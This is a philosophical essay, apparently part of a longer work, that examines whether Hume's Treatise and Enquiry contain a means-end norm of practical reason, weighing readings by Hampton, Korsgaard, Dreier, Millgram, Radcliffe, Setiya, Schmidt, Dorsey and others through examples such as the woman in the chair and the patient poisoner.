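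Hubin admits that this makes reasons less impressive than many philosophers would like. I might agree that I have a legal reason to do something, yet rightly think it doesn't matter at all to my decision. Hubin says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against what is rationally advisable for them. He uses "ought" to tell people what is advisable given their own values, and he accepts that some of them may not be interested, writing that "disinterest cannot be refuted".

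This is a good reply to Korsgaard, but it works partly because Hubin requires so little of the norm. Hampton had in mind an authority that the woman in the chair couldn't dismiss. If she tells Hubin that she doesn't care what her ends recommend, he can only repeat that they recommend getting up. Hume could agree without giving up anything in T 3.1.1, because this is a fact about her passions and what causes what. Hume needs the authority he rejects only if the norm has to bind people who don't care about complying with it. But someone can agree that her ends recommend getting up without calling her unreasonable for staying put, and Hubin doesn't say that Hume took that further step.

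### What the tortoise proves

If reasons come from desires, someone who doesn't care about the means-end norm still can't get a reason to comply with it from a desire to comply. James Dreier uses a story by Lewis Carroll to explain why in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997).

In Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he won't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if those premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this and has Achilles write it down as another premise, but still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles then asks him to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise responds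 in the same way, and months later they are still adding premises.

*Constructivism and particularism* concludes that recognizing a rule of inference as valid is different from reasoning with it. If we had to rely on our knowledge of the rules, we would have premises but no way to infer anything from them.

Dreier applies this to the rule that if you desire an end and believe that some action will achieve it, you ought to do that action. Suppose that the woman in the chair never goes from ends to means:

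1. She wants the persimmon and believes that she must get up to have it, but this doesn't move her.
2. We tell her that people ought to take the means to their ends, and she asks why she should care.
3. We somehow give her a desire to comply with this rule, and she sees that getting up would be a way of complying.
4. But complying is now just another end of hers, and getting up is a means to it. Since she doesn't go from ends to means, she stays in her chair.
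5. We give her a further desire, to act on her desire to comply, and she still doesn't move.

The norm therefore can't get its authority from a desire to comply with it. That desire would give her a reason to get up only if she already had reason to take the means to what she desires. This supports Hampton's opening premise. If there is a general norm about means, its authority over people doesn't depend on their wanting to obey it.

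Dreier doesn't think moral norms get the same support. Someone who cares nothing about honesty might come to want to be honest, and this desire would give her a reason to tell the truth. But someone who lacks the means-end norm can't get a reason to follow it this way, because without the norm no desire would give her a reason to do anything. Dreier can therefore agree with Hampton that the norm doesn't depend on desire while treating it as a special case. Hampton would presumably answer that if one norm can have authority without depending on desire, we can't object to moral norms just because their authority is supposed to be independent of desire too.

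Carroll's regress shows that extra premises can't make someone draw an inference, and the parallel regress about action shows that extra ends can't make someone take the means. Neither establishes a means-end norm, because neither shows that a person who refuses is making a mistake. The regress would be the same if there were no norm and people simply tended to be moved towards the means to their ends, which is more or less how Hume describes them. He would say that the woman who isn't moved in this way lacks a disposition that most of us have, and that giving her more passions won't supply it.

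The argument also applies only to someone who *never* goes from ends to means, and the woman in the chair presumably did so when she got dressed this morning. If she is merely having a lapse, a wish to be less idle might well get her up. An extra desire can correct an ordinary lapse, even though it can't make the norm binding.

### Giving up the norm

If a means-end norm needs an authority that doesn't come from desire, we can either accept that authority or give up the norm. Millgram (2022) takes the second option seriously in *Practical Nihilism*, where he defines nihilism about practical reasoning as the view that there is no such thing as rationally figuring out what to do.

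Millgram finds a two-part argument in Korsgaard's 1986 paper about instrumentalism, which lies between nihilism and more ambitious views such as Kant's. Korsgaard argues that any reason to move from nihilism to instrumentalism is also a reason to go further and accept norms about ends. She also argues that a nihilist can turn any instrumentalist objection to Kantianism against instrumentalism. For instance, an instrumentalist who complains that moral requirements are queer faces the same complaint about the requirement to take means. If he replies that the hotel guest obviously ought to leave by the window, the Kantian can say that some moral requirements are just as obvious.

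So instrumentalism is unstable, but that doesn't show whether we should accept further norms or reject the instrumental one too. Millgram says that Korsgaard accepts further norms only because she assumes that nobody who has to act can be a nihilist. If nihilism is an option, her argument is incomplete. The same is true of Hampton's argument that the instrumental norm needs objective authority. She used it to defend that authority, but Hume, as her 1995 article reads him, would use it to reject the norm.

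Millgram argues that people are much worse at means-end reasoning than they think, in order to make nihilism look like a real option. For centuries, physicians cared a great deal about curing their patients but hardly checked whether their treatments worked. More recently, many specialists kept injecting medical cement into fractured bones after two careful trials found it no better than a placebo. Millgram also considers a woman who reasons that sex could kill her, that she doesn't want to die, and that she therefore won't have sex. He puts the historical risk of dying in childbirth, over all of a woman's pregnancies, at 3 to 5 per cent, yet our ancestors were the people whom this reasoning didn't stop.

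Few of the people in Millgram's examples were clearly incoherent. A physician who bled his patients because he thought it would cure them was in the same position as the driver on 95 North, and a couple might think that children were worth a 4 per cent risk of death. The examples are good evidence that we are bad at finding out what works, but they don't show that nothing requires us to take the means we believe in. It is hard even to call a treatment ineffective without thinking of it as a means to something. Millgram admits in a note that parts of his argument depend on our grasp of means-end reasoning. He also points out that philosophers often take extreme positions to expose problems in moderate ones, as Descartes did with scepticism about the external world. Nihilism only has to be a live option for him to show that Korsgaard's argument is incomplete.

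One can also reject instrumentalism without becoming a nihilist or a Kantian. Millgram cites Joseph Raz, who denies that reasons for taking means are a distinct kind of reason but thinks that what is valuable gives us plenty of reasons. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that we can do without instrumental rationality because the patterns of reasoning it was supposed to explain were never really instrumental. Raz could say that the hotel guest ought to go through the window because his life is valuable. Hume can't easily say this, since he doesn't think we discover what is worth pursuing through reason. On Millgram's reading, Hume rejected instrumentalism in favor of nihilism.

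## Readings on which Hume keeps a means-end standard

Several philosophers accept most of what the sceptics find in the *Treatise* but reject their conclusion. They agree that reason, in Hume's sense, prescribes nothing, but they think he still had an account of practical reasoning. That account contains a means-end norm only if it implies that someone who neglects the means breaks a requirement of reason. If Hume can say only that the woman in the chair is idle, he can criticise her, but not for breaking such a requirement.

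### Radcliffe's instrumentalism without imperatives

Radcliffe (1997) argues for the formerly standard view that Hume was an instrumentalist. She objects that Hampton, Millgram and Korsgaard take their idea of practical reasoning from Kant and then find that Hume doesn't have it. In her view, instrumentalism need not include Kant's command to will the necessary means. Brod (2019), in *Tons kantianos em Hume*, reports Radcliffe's preferred definition of practical reasoning as inference that yields conclusions of practical importance. Such reasoning is instrumental if people reason about the means to their ends, while something other than reason alone determines the ends and how much each one matters.

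Radcliffe's definition is easier to satisfy than Millgram's, which requires reasoning to end in an intention or a desire. Radcliffe lets it end in a belief, provided the belief comes before the action and can help cause it.

Mason sets out Radcliffe's main example. Someone who has just had a success is about to meet a friend, and she reasons as follows:

1. Cruelty is vicious, so I ought to avoid being cruel.
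2. In this case, I can avoid being cruel only by not talking about my success.
3. So I ought not to talk about my success.

The opening belief, that cruelty is vicious, comes from a feeling. Cruelty displeases her when she considers it from what Hume calls the general point of view, which corrects for her own position and attachments, and this displeasure causes the belief. She then uses ordinary causal reasoning, based on evidence that talking about one's success makes other people jealous. Her conclusion depends on both the feeling and the reasoning.

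The most important passage Radcliffe cites is T 414, where Hume says that our actions vary as our reasoning about causes varies. She also cites his discussion of animals at T 176, which may be better evidence. Hume says that in adapting means to ends we are "guided by reason and design", and he infers that animals are too, because they behave as we do. Anyone who thinks Hume gave reason no practical role has to account for this sentence. But a dog is guided by reason in this sense when it keeps away from a fire, and if it walked into the fire, most of us would think it was ill rather than that it had violated a requirement.

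Radcliffe also tries to bring Hume's remark about insufficient means closer to Kant. She points out that a means is insufficient when it lacks something necessary to the end, and adds that anyone who takes an interest in an end takes an interest at least in what is necessary to it. That may well be true, but it describes what people are interested in, and the woman in the chair is a counterexample if she is possible at all.

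Suppose the person with the good news believes all three steps and boasts anyway. Mason explains that, on Radcliffe's account, she is not practically irrational. She is "less than a morally virtuous person", because she lacks the disposition to respond to her belief by keeping quiet. So on Radcliffe's account Hume can criticise her, but because cruelty is vicious, not because she broke a rule about means.

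This is clearer with a different end, such as eating a persimmon. Nobody is vicious for going without one, so the woman in the chair can begin only with the belief that she would enjoy it. She can then correctly conclude that getting up would bring her something she would enjoy, but that conclusion contains no "ought". Similarly, suppose a man wants to hurt his friend and knows that boasting would do it, but can't be bothered. Under a means-end norm, he would be as much at fault as anyone else who neglects the means to an end. Radcliffe's example gives no grounds for faulting him, since he did what a kind person would have done.

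Radcliffe could reply that Hume considers prudence a virtue, and that the lazy man lacks something like it. She says that insisting that prudence is a requirement of rationality, when Hume treats it as part of morality, begs the question about reason's authority. This is a reasonable defence of Hume, but it means accepting the sceptics' point that the lazy man's fault is not one of reason.

Against accounts of this kind, Korsgaard also argues that a rational person does something because she recognises that reason makes it necessary, whereas Hume recognises only causal necessity. If a belief merely causes someone to keep quiet, she can predict what she will do, as a spectator might, but she isn't acting on a consideration that she regards as a reason. Mason answers on Radcliffe's behalf that Korsgaard assumes that good practical reasoning must consist in responding to rational necessity,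 which Hume's defenders deny. Hume's account of the virtues also lets him say more about how people act than that their feelings drive them.

Mason's answer shows that Hume could have had a respectable theory of practical thought without Korsgaard's kind of necessity, but not that his theory included a means-end norm. Radcliffe and Millgram disagree about whether Hume's causal reasoning should be called practical, but they agree that a person who reasons correctly about the means and then ignores them has made no mistake of reason.

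Radcliffe's book *Hume, Passion, and Action* (2018) revises the historical background to this dispute but does less to settle it. She argues that many writers before Hume, including rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and Ralph Cudworth, already held that reason alone cannot arouse a passion. Hume's original contribution was the claim that if reason needs our inclinations to produce a passion, it also needs them to control one. Her history counts against treating the phrase "reason alone" as a sign of scepticism about practical reason, since firm believers in reason's authority could have used it too.

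The book also allows for self-control. People can deliberately imagine pleasures and pains to set one passion against another, and the woman in the chair might get herself to move by picturing the taste of the fruit. Hume can therefore explain how she could overcome her inaction, but he still hasn't said that reason requires her to.

### The premise that Setiya denies

Kieran Setiya's "Hume on Practical Reason" (2004) objects to an assumption that the sceptics rarely state. Their argument needs something like the following steps:

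1. Passions and actions can neither agree nor conflict with reason, in Hume's sense of the word.
2. If there are standards for moving from beliefs and passions to new desires and actions, reason in that sense must supply them.
3. So, for Hume, there are no such standards.

Setiya accepts the opening premise and denies the second. Persu, who prefers Setiya's account to Hampton's, explains that the account relies on a comparison with causal inference. Hume argues in Book 1 that reason does not determine us to expect the future to resemble the past, but Setiya finds no suggestion in that section that such expectations are unwarranted or that reason requires us to give them up. Likewise, on this account, Hume's claim that reason doesn't produce our passions doesn't imply that he thinks they arise without any standard. Setiya calls the move from beliefs and passions to desire and action practical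 inference. On this reading, Hume avoids calling it reason only because he has defined reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood.

Kong similarly objects to treating Hume's attack on "philosophical reason" as an attack on all practical reason. Philosophical reason is the faculty with which rationalists claimed to discover necessary truths.

On Setiya's account, not all practical inference goes from ends to means. Hume says that love produces benevolence through "the original constitution of the mind". If you love your sister, you come to want her to be happy, and you need not see her happiness as a means to something you already wanted. Neither love nor the mind's constitution is a desire, but the mind's constitution explains how love gives rise to one. An instrumentalist who claims that every new desire comes from an older one has missed this part of Hume's psychology.

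Setiya gets the standards for practical inference from Hume's ethics. On this reading, we make practical inferences well to the extent that the dispositions behind them are virtuous, so we can't assess an inference without considering what it is about. Persu reports that Setiya calls this view "a radical anti-instrumentalism". A poisoner who carefully measures the right dose doesn't meet the standard, however effective his method. A means-end norm would require the same of him as of a doctor. Setiya therefore gives Hume an answer to the sceptics by attributing to him a theory with no separate standard for means.

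The comparison with causal inference may also be less helpful than it looks. Hume not only refrains from condemning causal inference but also lists "rules by which to judge of causes and effects", which apply to any subject. He gives no similar list for moving from belief to passion. Setiya can point to the virtues instead, but they are a different kind of standard, since they concern what a person cares about as well as how she moves from one state of mind to the next.

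Persu agrees with Setiya but raises another difficulty. If the standards depend on the psychology human beings happen to have, it isn't clear what entitles us to criticise someone whose psychology is different. Hampton could use this to repeat her point that calling someone vicious isn't the same as calling him mistaken. But that point relies on her view that calling someone irrational must mean calling him mistaken, and Setiya could reply that practical inference can go wrong in other ways.

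### Strict and looser talk in the Treatise

Hume sometimes speaks more loosely about reason, and a defender of the means-end reading might look for the norm in those passages. Sturgeon found three models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise*. The sceptical one rests on Hume's corrections on T 416 and T 459. Millgram calls the other two "richer" but doesn't say what they are.

The *Treatise* might offer something richer in two places, whether or not Sturgeon had them in mind. On T 416, Hume allows a loose way of speaking, which he then corrects, in which we call a passion unreasonable because of the false judgment behind it. There is also the popular sense of "reason", which refers to the calm passions. Hume says on T 583 that the reason which can oppose our passions is only "a general calm determination of the passions, founded on some distant view or reflection". In this sense, a person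 would go against reason when a violent passion defeated a calm one.

The table applies each way of speaking to three people from the earlier examples: the driver who wrongly believes that 95 North goes to Memphis, Howard with his horror of needles, and the woman in the chair.

| Way of speaking | Passages | The driver | Howard | The woman in the chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | T 416, T 458–459 | Only his belief is unreasonable | Nothing is unreasonable | Nothing is unreasonable |
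| Loose | T 416 | His choice is unreasonable because his belief is false | Nothing is unreasonable | Nothing is unreasonable |
| Popular | T 417–418, T 583 | Nothing need be unreasonable | His horror of needles has defeated his love of life, so he acts against "reason" | No violent passion opposes her desire, so nothing is unreasonable |

The popular sense is the most promising for an instrumentalist, because it lets Hume say in ordinary language that Howard acted against reason. But it concerns which passion prevails, so Howard would be just as unreasonable in this sense if the needles frightened him into calmly giving up the end of living past fifty. It also does not apply to the woman in the chair, because by stipulation no rival desire is keeping her there. She is not unreasonable in any of these senses for neglecting the means.

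### Appendix 1 of the Enquiry

Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* is often thought more favourable to instrumentalism. Its first appendix gives five arguments against basing morality on reason alone, and Millgram thinks the fifth has "a distinctly instrumentalist cast". It concerns a man who exercises for his health. Asked why he wants to be healthy, he may say that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure".

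After that, Hume says, it is absurd to ask for a reason. Schmidt, in *Hume and the Unity of Reasons*, infers from this wording that if asking for a reason is absurd only at the end of the chain, the earlier answers presumably did give reasons. The man's need for health in his work would then be a reason for him to exercise. Schmidt proposes a view in the spirit of Hume on which reasons are what people believe about pleasures, pains and means, and passions give these reasons their weight.

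In Schmidt's main example, Solaika sees a toddler fall into a pond. She wants to save him, believes she must jump in to do so, and doesn't want to get wet. Her desire to save him is much stronger than her aversion to getting wet, so the danger to the child weighs more with her and she jumps. If she let him drown to stay dry, she would be giving his danger too little weight. Schmidt explains the proper weight by the force that a passion naturally has in human beings, which depends on what observers would approve of.

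This reading fits the appendix better than Millgram's claim that nothing could count as a reason for action. But it has the same limitation as Radcliffe's account, because someone who leaves a child to drown has gone wrong by caring too little, even if she has also broken a rule about means. Hume's word "reason" is also weaker evidence than Schmidt suggests, because we can ask for the reason why a man exercises when we want an explanation rather than a justification, just as we can ask for the reason why a bridge fell down.

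Another passage in the appendix seems to satisfy even Millgram's definition of practical reasoning, because it describes deliberation that ends in a choice. A man considering whether to help a brother or a benefactor compares all the circumstances and then fixes his "choice or approbation". But Hume introduces the case to contrast it with geometry, where someone uses the known relations in a triangle to infer an unknown one. The man has to know all the relevant facts before he chooses, and his choice adds no new fact. Hume separates reasoning from the choice that follows it, much as he does in the *Treatise*.

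Adrian Piper, in *Hume's Metaethics*, finds in both the *Treatise* and the *Enquiry* the doctrine that we learn through reason that desirable objects exist and how to get them, but that reason doesn't determine what we finally want. Hume adds in the *Enquiry* that we would be indifferent to the means if we were indifferent to the end, which closely resembles what he says on T 414 about objects that don't affect us. Piper concludes that Hume satisfies the two essential conditions of a model on which rationality consists in maximising utility. The passages about reason support the comparison between the books, but not a requirement to maximise anything. Hume had said on T 416 that preferring one's acknowledged lesser good isn't contrary to reason, and he doesn't retract this in anything Piper quotes from the *Enquiry*.

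### Whether Hume changed his mind

Millgram suggests that the appendix sounds more instrumentalist because Hume had by then withdrawn the view that ideas of the same object differ only in vivacity (T 636). Millgram says a more flexible theory of ideas may have allowed Hume to admit means-end reasoning.

Millgram offers this only as a possibility and admits that it doesn't explain enough. In particular, it doesn't show how the fifth argument of the *Enquiry* appendix could be compatible with the first four. If Hume had come to believe that reason can require us to take the means to our ends, it would be odd for him to announce this in the last of five arguments for limiting what reason can do.

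The withdrawal on T 636 also concerns a different problem. Radcliffe describes work by Jennifer Smalligan Marušić, who traces the change to the variety of ways of conceiving that we find by introspection, which can't all be reduced to degrees of vivacity. This variety helps Hume explain belief. To become an instrumentalist, he would also have had to decide that desires are a kind of idea, or at least have content that reason can assess, and that reason requires us to desire the means to what we already want. Hume mentions neither step in the passage. Brod quotes J. L. Mackie's remark that Hume wasn't interested in questions of meaning, which is another reason to doubt that a change in his theory of content changed his view of action.

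Hume's own comments on his early work don't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the relation between the early and later works a difficult issue of interpretation, and notes that Hume regretted publishing the *Treatise* when he did. In a notice to the 1777 edition of his later works, he asked readers to treat only those works as containing his philosophical principles. That favours relying on the *Enquiry* where the two books conflict. But he also wrote there that most of the principles and reasonings in the new volume had already appeared in the *Treatise*, so he doesn't seem to have thought he had reversed himself on many subjects.

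Hume's *Dissertation on the Passions*, published in 1757, six years after the *Enquiry*, is better evidence on whether he changed his mind. In it he says that reason "in a strict sense", meaning the judgment of truth and falsehood, can never by itself be a motive to the will. He still had the definition that sceptical readers rely on, and still drew a conclusion about motives from it. The *Enquiry* doesn't repeat that actions cannot be unreasonable, so a reader who knew only that book could combine its account of reason with a means-end norm. But that omission is not enough to support the change-of-mind hypothesis, which needs some sign that Hume had come to accept the norm.

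### Whether reason has authority over belief

Sceptical readers usually suppose that, for Hume, reason can tell us what we ought not to believe but not what we ought not to do. Setiya's comparison with causal inference casts doubt on this contrast, and Karl Schafer's *Hume and Practical Reason: Against the Normative Authority of Reason* (2015) raises the general issue of reason's authority in its subtitle. If reason has no authority of its own over belief either, its lack of authority over action doesn't show that Hume was especially sceptical about practical matters.

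There is support for this reading in Book 1. Hume argues that causal inference depends on custom, and that we can't give a non-circular argument for the assumption that nature is uniform. Towards the end of the book he says that we ought to assent to reason where it is lively and "mixes itself with some propensity" (T 270), and that otherwise it has no title to influence us. Scholars call this the Title Principle. Here Hume uses "ought" about reasoning, but he makes its authority depend partly on our inclinations. Anyone who says that Hume can't base an "ought" about action on inclination would have to explain why he does something so similar for belief.

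Schmidt thinks that Hume later found a better basis for belief. In the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he describes a "pre-established harmony" between the course of nature and the order of our ideas. Schmidt follows Hsueh Qu's interpretation, on which we begin by trusting our faculties, use them to investigate themselves, and become more justified in trusting them when they prove reliable. Such beliefs are justified partly because they tend to be true. Schmidt sees nothing external that actions have to match in the same way, so a difference between belief and action remains. But she doesn't think this makes Hume a sceptic about practical reasons. Citing an earlier paper by Schafer (2008), she takes Hume's remarks about reason to concern the faculty that forms beliefs, which leaves open whether we deliberate well or badly in other ways.

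It is hard to get a means-end norm from any of these accounts of belief. If the standard is truth, the woman in the chair meets it, because she is right about where the persimmon is and how to get it. If reasoning has authority only when it mixes with some propensity, a similar principle for action would give her reasoning authority only if she felt some inclination to get up. She feels none, so her reasoning would lack authority in the case where an instrumentalist needs it to have some.

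## Whether Hume criticises imprudence by sentiment instead of reason

Hume explains blame as a feeling, so he can criticise people who neglect what they care about without saying that reason condemns them. When we consider a character trait that usually does harm, we feel a kind of displeasure, and that displeasure is our disapproval.

### From a trait to a feeling of disapproval

Suppose a shopkeeper wants above all to leave his daughter a thriving shop. He knows that it will fail unless he keeps accounts, and year after year he doesn't keep them. On Hume's theory, we come to blame him roughly like this:

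1. We take the missing accounts as a sign of something lasting in him, namely negligence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hume thinks a person is to blame for an action only if an enduring passion or trait caused it, which is why we don't blame people for accidents.
2. We work out by causal reasoning what negligence usually leads to, such as debts, unpaid suppliers and a worried family.
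3. Through sympathy, we feel some of the distress that these effects cause.
4. We take up the general point of view, so a rival across the street who is delighted by the missing accounts has to set his own interest aside.
5. The displeasure that remains is disapproval, and because of it we count negligence among the shopkeeper's faults.

Kong stresses Hume's remark in the *Enquiry* that "much reasoning should precede" a moral feeling, because we have to establish facts and compare cases before we can respond properly. But reasoning alone doesn't make us disapprove of negligence. Someone who could trace all its effects but felt nothing about any of them would have no objection to it.

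The verdict also doesn't depend on how things turn out, because we judge traits by what they tend to produce. If a rich aunt pays off the shopkeeper's debts, he is still negligent. Hume makes the corresponding point about good traits when he says "virtue in rags is still virtue" (T 584), even in a dungeon where it can do nobody any good.

### Hume's texts on prudence

In section 6 of the *Enquiry*, "Of Qualities Useful to Ourselves", Hume applies this account to imprudence. He says that we immediately blame a quality that harms its owner or makes him unfit for business, such as indolence, negligence, lack of method, obstinacy, fickleness or rashness. He praises discretion, industry and frugality. Without discretion, he says, great abilities can be fatal to their owner, just as the giant Polyphemus's size and strength only made him more exposed once he was blinded. According to *An Allusion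 in Hume's An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals Identified*, he took the thought from Joseph Addison. In the book's conclusion, Hume says that personal merit consists entirely in mental qualities that are useful or agreeable to their owner or to others. Industry is useful mainly to the industrious, so a spectator with nothing to gain approves of it for their sake.

The same section of the *Enquiry* discusses strength of mind, in which calm passions prevail over violent ones. Hume observes that everyone wants to be happy but few succeed, and he attributes much of this to a lack of strength of mind. When we consider our aims from a distance, we prefer some to others and make general resolutions accordingly. But when some pleasure is close, we abandon our resolution for a small enjoyment and regret it for a long time. Calm passions formed the resolution, but people credit it to reason,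 which Hume calls "a natural abuse of terms".

This passage is about as close as Hume comes to describing instrumental incoherence, since the weak-minded person has an end and a resolution but doesn't carry the resolution out. Yet Hume also says here that we misuse words if we call the resolution a product of reason. That counts against the suggestion that he had become an instrumentalist by 1751.

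He had said much the same in the *Treatise*, where he calls strength of mind a virtue and admits that nobody has it all the time (T 418). It need not feel like a struggle, since Hume says in *Of the causes of the violent passions* that a passion usually causes no noticeable agitation once it has become a settled principle of action. A strong-minded shopkeeper would do the accounts every Friday evening without having to force himself.

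Hume explains weakness of mind in most detail in T 3.2.7, on the origin of government. Near objects strike the imagination more vividly than remote ones, and UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* quote his remark that only "a great superiority of value" can make up for this. Even when we are fully convinced that the remote object is better, "we are not able to regulate our actions by this judgment". So people who benefit enormously from a peaceful society will endanger it for a trivial immediate advantage. This resembles neglecting a means to an end, because respecting other people's property is how everyone secures the peace they want. The resemblance isn't exact, since one theft rarely brings a society down, and the thief need not believe that his honesty on this occasion is necessary for peace.

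Hume thinks we can't change people's tendency to prefer a nearer good to a greater one, so his remedy is to change their circumstances. A society can give a few people, the magistrates, an immediate interest in enforcing justice, and they then make it everyone else's immediate interest to obey. People agree to this because they prefer the greater good when both goods are still a long way off. Hume says in *Of Political Society* that if everyone always saw how justice served their interest, and had the strength of mind to stick to it, there would never have been any government.

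Hume treats our tendency to sacrifice a greater good to a nearer one as a common weakness to be managed, and says that our preference for the greater good at a distance gives rise to what we call reason "in an improper sense" (T 536). He does not say that reason forbids the sacrifice, though this would have been a natural place to say so if he thought it did.

### Traits and single choices

A means-end norm applies to what a person intends at a particular time, while Hume's standard applies to character. Suppose the woman in the chair is normally energetic, and her failure to fetch the persimmon is a ten-minute lapse. She has violated the norm, but a spectator who knew her well would find almost nothing to blame, because the lapse isn't a sign of any lasting quality.

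Hume can also blame people who never violate the norm. We can comply with the wide-scope version of the norm by giving up the end. A man might take up the cello, then Greek, then beekeeping, and sincerely abandon each as soon as it becomes hard work. He never intends an end while neglecting the means to it, so he complies with the norm. But he is fickle, which Hume lists as a fault.

Mason uses this emphasis on character to distinguish two kinds of Humean theory. "Action-theoretic" Humeans, such as Hubin, begin with a general account of how desires and beliefs lead to action, and judge an action by whether it serves the agent's ends, whatever they are. "Virtue-theoretic" Humeans begin with an ideal of character and treat good practical thinking as part of it. They can still criticise lazy and inefficient people for neglecting the means to their ends, but they regard this as one practical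 defect among others, including imprudence and injustice. Mason thinks "instrumentalist" is a misleading label for this view.

Hume counts indolence and lack of method as faults, so he can accept Mason's list. But he does so because they usually harm the people who have them. If indolence generally did people good, Hume would not object to it, whereas a means-end norm would still forbid us to intend an end and neglect the means.

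Korsgaard anticipated a defence of this kind and objected that it would reduce Hume's quarrel with the rationalists to one about words. "Virtue" would play the same role in his theory as "reason" does in theirs, and he would have to admit that a norm about means depends on norms about ends. Mason replies that the quarrel is still real, because Hume gives sentiment a role in good practical thinking that Clarke and Wollaston denied it. His standard is also meant to have authority only over human beings, who share certain feelings, and not over every rational being.

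That answers the charge that the dispute is merely verbal. But Mason concedes Korsgaard's other point, allowing that principles about our sentiments direct us to adopt certain ends. So when Hume blames the shopkeeper, he relies both on the man's desire for his shop to thrive and on our feeling that debt and ruin are bad things to bring on oneself and one's family.

### The agent's standpoint and the spectator's

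A means-end norm takes the agent's ends as given and requires only that his intentions fit them. Hume's spectator sympathises with the agent but also with everyone else the trait affects.

In *Humean Rationality*, Tasset (2025) makes this "judicious spectator" central to an argument that Hume's theory of practical rationality was normative and not purely instrumental. Tasset's main opponent is the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that Hume only describes how people deliberate. Even on Rawls's account, Hume's deliberators can not only look for means but also make vague desires more definite, schedule conflicting desires, and weigh their final ends when no schedule will accommodate them all. Tasset argues that weighing ends is a normative task, and points out that Rawls treats it as one in his own theory of justice.

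This doesn't show that Hume thought so. When a man wonders whether to give up wine for his health, his calm desire for health may simply prove stronger once he has thought about it. Hume can fully describe this process without saying that the man's desires ought to have ended up with those strengths. The judicious spectator is better evidence for Tasset, because spectators judge people to be better or worse. But they do this by approving and disapproving, and a sceptical reader can accept that. Tasset also grants in a note that it isn't easy to determine whether Hume was a radical sceptic even about instrumental reason. So we could accept Tasset's main conclusion and still think that Hume had no means-end norm.

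Kong goes further and calls the appraisal of character a form of practical reason. Kong places Hume in a tradition in which people use practical reason to put their shared values into words, and to ask what their ends reveal about them and how others will judge them. Sceptical readers, in Kong's view, assume instead that practical reason must prescribe particular actions by some formal procedure. On Kong's reading, someone could go wrong in Hume's sense by isolating herself through antisocial behaviour, without breaking any rule of thought.

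Kong is right that Hume says a lot about how people think about conduct. But Kong agrees with Hampton that for Hume "there are no rational standards of action", at least apart from the common practices in which people judge one another. Someone who denies that Hume held a means-end norm could accept this. The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call practical reason, and Hume's usage favours the sceptics. He allows that reasoning can prepare the way for a judgement of character, but says that the "final sentence" probably depends on a feeling.

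### Whether disapproval gives the agent a reason

If a means-end norm binds us, the shopkeeper can't dismiss it by saying that he doesn't care about norms. It is less clear what force other people's disapproval has for him. It often gives him a motive, because we pick up other people's opinions of us through sympathy. Hume says we can even come to dislike a trait that is useful to us merely because it displeases others. He also thinks that someone who lacks a virtuous motive may hate himself for it and do the right thing out of a sense of duty (T 479). But if the shopkeeper is indifferent to what anyone, including himself, feels about him, neither disapproval nor self-hatred will move him.

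Dorsey argues that Hume would say the shopkeeper has a reason anyway. He rejects both the sceptical reading and the "internalist" one, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it serves one of his desires. His main evidence is Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste", which says that some people's responses to literature are defective. The standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in making comparisons, and freedom from prejudice. Dorsey argues as follows:

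1. Our feelings about art can meet this standard or fall short of it.
2. Hume thinks that moral feelings work in the same way as feelings about art.
3. He doesn't separate the feelings with which we judge character from those that move us to act, since he says that taste "becomes a motive to action".
4. So our motives can also fall short of the standard.
5. Hume thinks that morality teaches us how to live, so the standard must give reasons even to people whom it doesn't move.

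Dorsey imagines a man who could save a continent from starvation by giving up his lollipop but can't be persuaded to do it. The man has an overwhelming reason to give it up. His refusal shows terrible taste, even though he may reason perfectly well.

Dorsey applies the same idea to prudence through Hume's "sensible knave", who benefits from other people's honesty and cheats whenever he can get away with it. Hume says such people give up "the invaluable enjoyment of a character" for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Dorsey takes this to mean that the knave has compared two kinds of enjoyment badly. On this reading, justice is in the knave's true interest, and he has a prudential reason to be just regardless of what he wants.

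The argument has some weak steps. Taste can give rise to motives, but not every motive is an exercise of taste. Hunger, for instance, isn't. For his final step Dorsey cites Hume's statement that moral speculation aims "to teach us our duty". But Hume writes this while presenting one side of a debate, before he suggests that both sides may be right. Hume also admits that if a man's heart doesn't rebel against the knave's way of thinking, it will be hard to find an answer that satisfies him. Dorsey can rightly reply that failing to persuade the knave is different from showing that he has no reason to be just, but Hume doesn't draw this distinction himself.

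Even if Dorsey is right, he hasn't found a means-end norm. On his reading, our reasons come from what people with good taste would want, not from the ends we actually have. He says that a fan of *Die Hard* who can't yet enjoy Antonioni has reason to skip *Die Hard* and try *Vertigo* as a step towards Antonioni, whereas a means-end norm wouldn't count against watching *Die Hard*.

### The patient poisoner

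Suppose a man intends to inherit his uncle's house and believes that only poison will get it for him. He studies the doses, befriends the cook, and waits eight months for the right evening, twice resisting the temptation to hurry. He has intended every means he believed necessary, so he has complied fully with the means-end norm. Someone who accepts that norm can still condemn him, but only by appealing to a different norm.

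Hume can condemn the nephew directly, because a spectator sympathises with the uncle and feels horror at the nephew's cruelty and treachery. It is less clear what the spectator should feel about the nephew's patience, industry and strength of mind, which Hume would normally praise. Hume sometimes seems to allow a mixed verdict. In an appendix to the *Enquiry* he quotes the historian Livy's portrait of Hannibal, which praises his prudence in danger and his tireless work but also lists great vices, including inhuman cruelty. In the *Treatise*, however, he says that courage and ambition without benevolence are fit only to make "a tyrant and public robber" (T 604). He says the same of judgment and capacity, which do good or harm depending on the passions that direct them. By that standard, the nephew's efficiency makes him more dangerous, and we have no reason to admire it.

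The closest Hume could come to getting a means-end norm from sentiment is general approval of people who follow through on their plans. Spectators will usually approve, because most plans are harmless and most people benefit from carrying them out. But their approval depends on those facts, so they can withdraw it when someone plans a murder.

If the nephew had an equally malicious brother who never got round to buying the poison, the brother would violate the means-end norm, like the man who can't be bothered to hurt his friend by boasting. Hume's spectator would detest the brother's malice but be very glad he was lazy.

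## Whether Hume's account supports the consistency rules of decision theory

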